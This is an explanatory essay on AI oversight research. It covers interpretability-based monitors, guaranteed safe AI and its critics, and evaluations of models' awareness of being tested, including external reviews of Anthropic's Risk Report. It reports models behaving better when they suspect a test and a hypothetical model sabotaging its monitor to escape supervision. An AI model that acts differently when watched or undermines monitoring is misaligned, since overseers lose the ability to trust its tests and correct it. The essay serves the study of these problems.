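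The team thinks interpretability is good at suggesting explanations but poor at giving complete ones, so it looks for questions that don't need a complete explanation. Suppose a model introduces a security hole into the code that monitors it. Investigators want to know whether the model was confused or trying to escape supervision, because the two call for very different responses. They need evidence about a single action, which is much easier to get than proof that a model will never do such a thing.

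Lindsey gives similar reasons for the change at Anthropic, and adds that it is becoming less dependable to supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This reasoning often reveals misbehaviour. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read the activations directly could catch misbehaviour that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

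*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one method for doing this, which turns activations into ordinary sentences. An autoencoder converts data into another form from which it can rebuild the original, and here the other form is text. If the rebuilt activation is close to the real one, the text must have carried much of the information. But Sutter and colleagues' mappings performed perfectly without explaining anything, so a close match doesn't prove that the network interprets the text as a human reader would.

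Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so Hendrycks and Hiscott were largely right on that point. But "almost no return" no longer fairly describes research on what happens inside these models.

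### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers still want guarantees and hope to get them without understanding the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a system with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that world model.

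Imagine an AI that controls the gates of a dam. The world model is

new level = old level + inflow − outflow

and the specification is that the level must never exceed 50 metres. If the level is 48 metres and rain can raise it by at most 5 metres in the next hour, the verifier accepts any plan that releases at least 3 metres of water in that hour. It doesn't matter how the AI arrived at the plan. This is much like the certificates that let a small checker confirm the answer of a solver nobody trusts.

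The approach therefore avoids the problem that people understand a network's parts poorly, but the other causes of failure remain. For example, if a gate jams, the real outflow will differ from the outflow in the equation.

Andrew Dickson develops this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, so people can prove things about the physical world only as far as their models of it are accurate and their measurements complete. The biology of the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, is too complex to model well enough. Someone who receives a machine with a safety proof can't rely on the proof either, because someone still has to inspect the machine. Dickson also doubts that AI will make any of this much easier before it becomes dangerous.

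Supporters can partly answer this by saying that a world model doesn't have to be exact to be useful, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. The model that could have exposed Mars Polar Lander's fault was of this kind. But a model that allows for too much makes every plan look unsafe. If any amount of rain might fall, no setting of the gates can be proved adequate. And if a person might do anything with a chatbot's answer, hardly any useful answer can be proved harmless.

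Dickson's doubts about help from AI now look too pessimistic, at least for software and mathematics. AI agents wrote and proved the compression program lean-zip, and Lean has checked Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But those tasks have exact definitions, and even on that kind of task the prover accepted a faulty encryption program from Philipp's agent. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't give engineers a definition of harm or a model of the human body. Guaranteed safe AI looks most promising where engineers have a good model and a clear specification, as they do for many chips and some industrial machinery.

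### Reading a model's internals before release

Developers already use interpretability when they assess new models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. When Anthropic tested that model for misbehaviour before its release in September 2025, its responses sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence, because the model might behave worse if it treated the situation as real.

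Researchers found patterns of activity that accompanied the model's recognition that it was being tested, suppressed them and repeated the tests. Misbehaviour became more common in some tests, so the original results had depended partly on that recognition. Anthropic included the finding in its assessment and released the model. Ordinary testing would have struggled to show whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test or would have done so anyway, since testers can't remove that recognition just by asking. But the experiment covered only the patterns researchers had found and the scenarios they tried.

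Anthropic now measures this more systematically. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice:

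| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that in 100 transcripts the model suspects a test 43 times and behaves well every time, and that it misbehaves in 2 of the other 57. The audit reports a rate of 2%. If people's real requests never make the model suspect a test, the rate in use could be 2 in 57, or 3.5%. If the suspicion made no difference, 2% would be about right, and the audit would need no correction.

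The audit also has a trusted base. Its figures are right only if the tools read the activations correctly and the judge model interprets those readings correctly.

### What METR concluded from Anthropic's evidence

A company deciding whether a model is safe to use has to combine such findings with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in a chain of eight claims. It claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment in particular contexts.

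This looks like how engineers combine guarantees, but each step is a judgement of probability. Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. These reasons would be most convincing if no single problem could undermine more than one of them. A model that recognises tests could undermine several, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more widespread than it believes. Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic has considered the right threats, which resembles an engineer's assumption that a specification is complete.

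Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), its February rating had been "very low", and it attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already questioned Anthropic's evidence twice that year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, because the model might recognise them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk that the same model might automate research, and found that Anthropic had not shown this risk to be very low. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, had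 since appeared.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

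Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence suggested.

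Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted Anthropic's rating, but not that anyone had established what the models were like inside. A judgement based on models' limited ability has to change as they improve. When Anthropic published the report, its staff were already making heavy use of Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.
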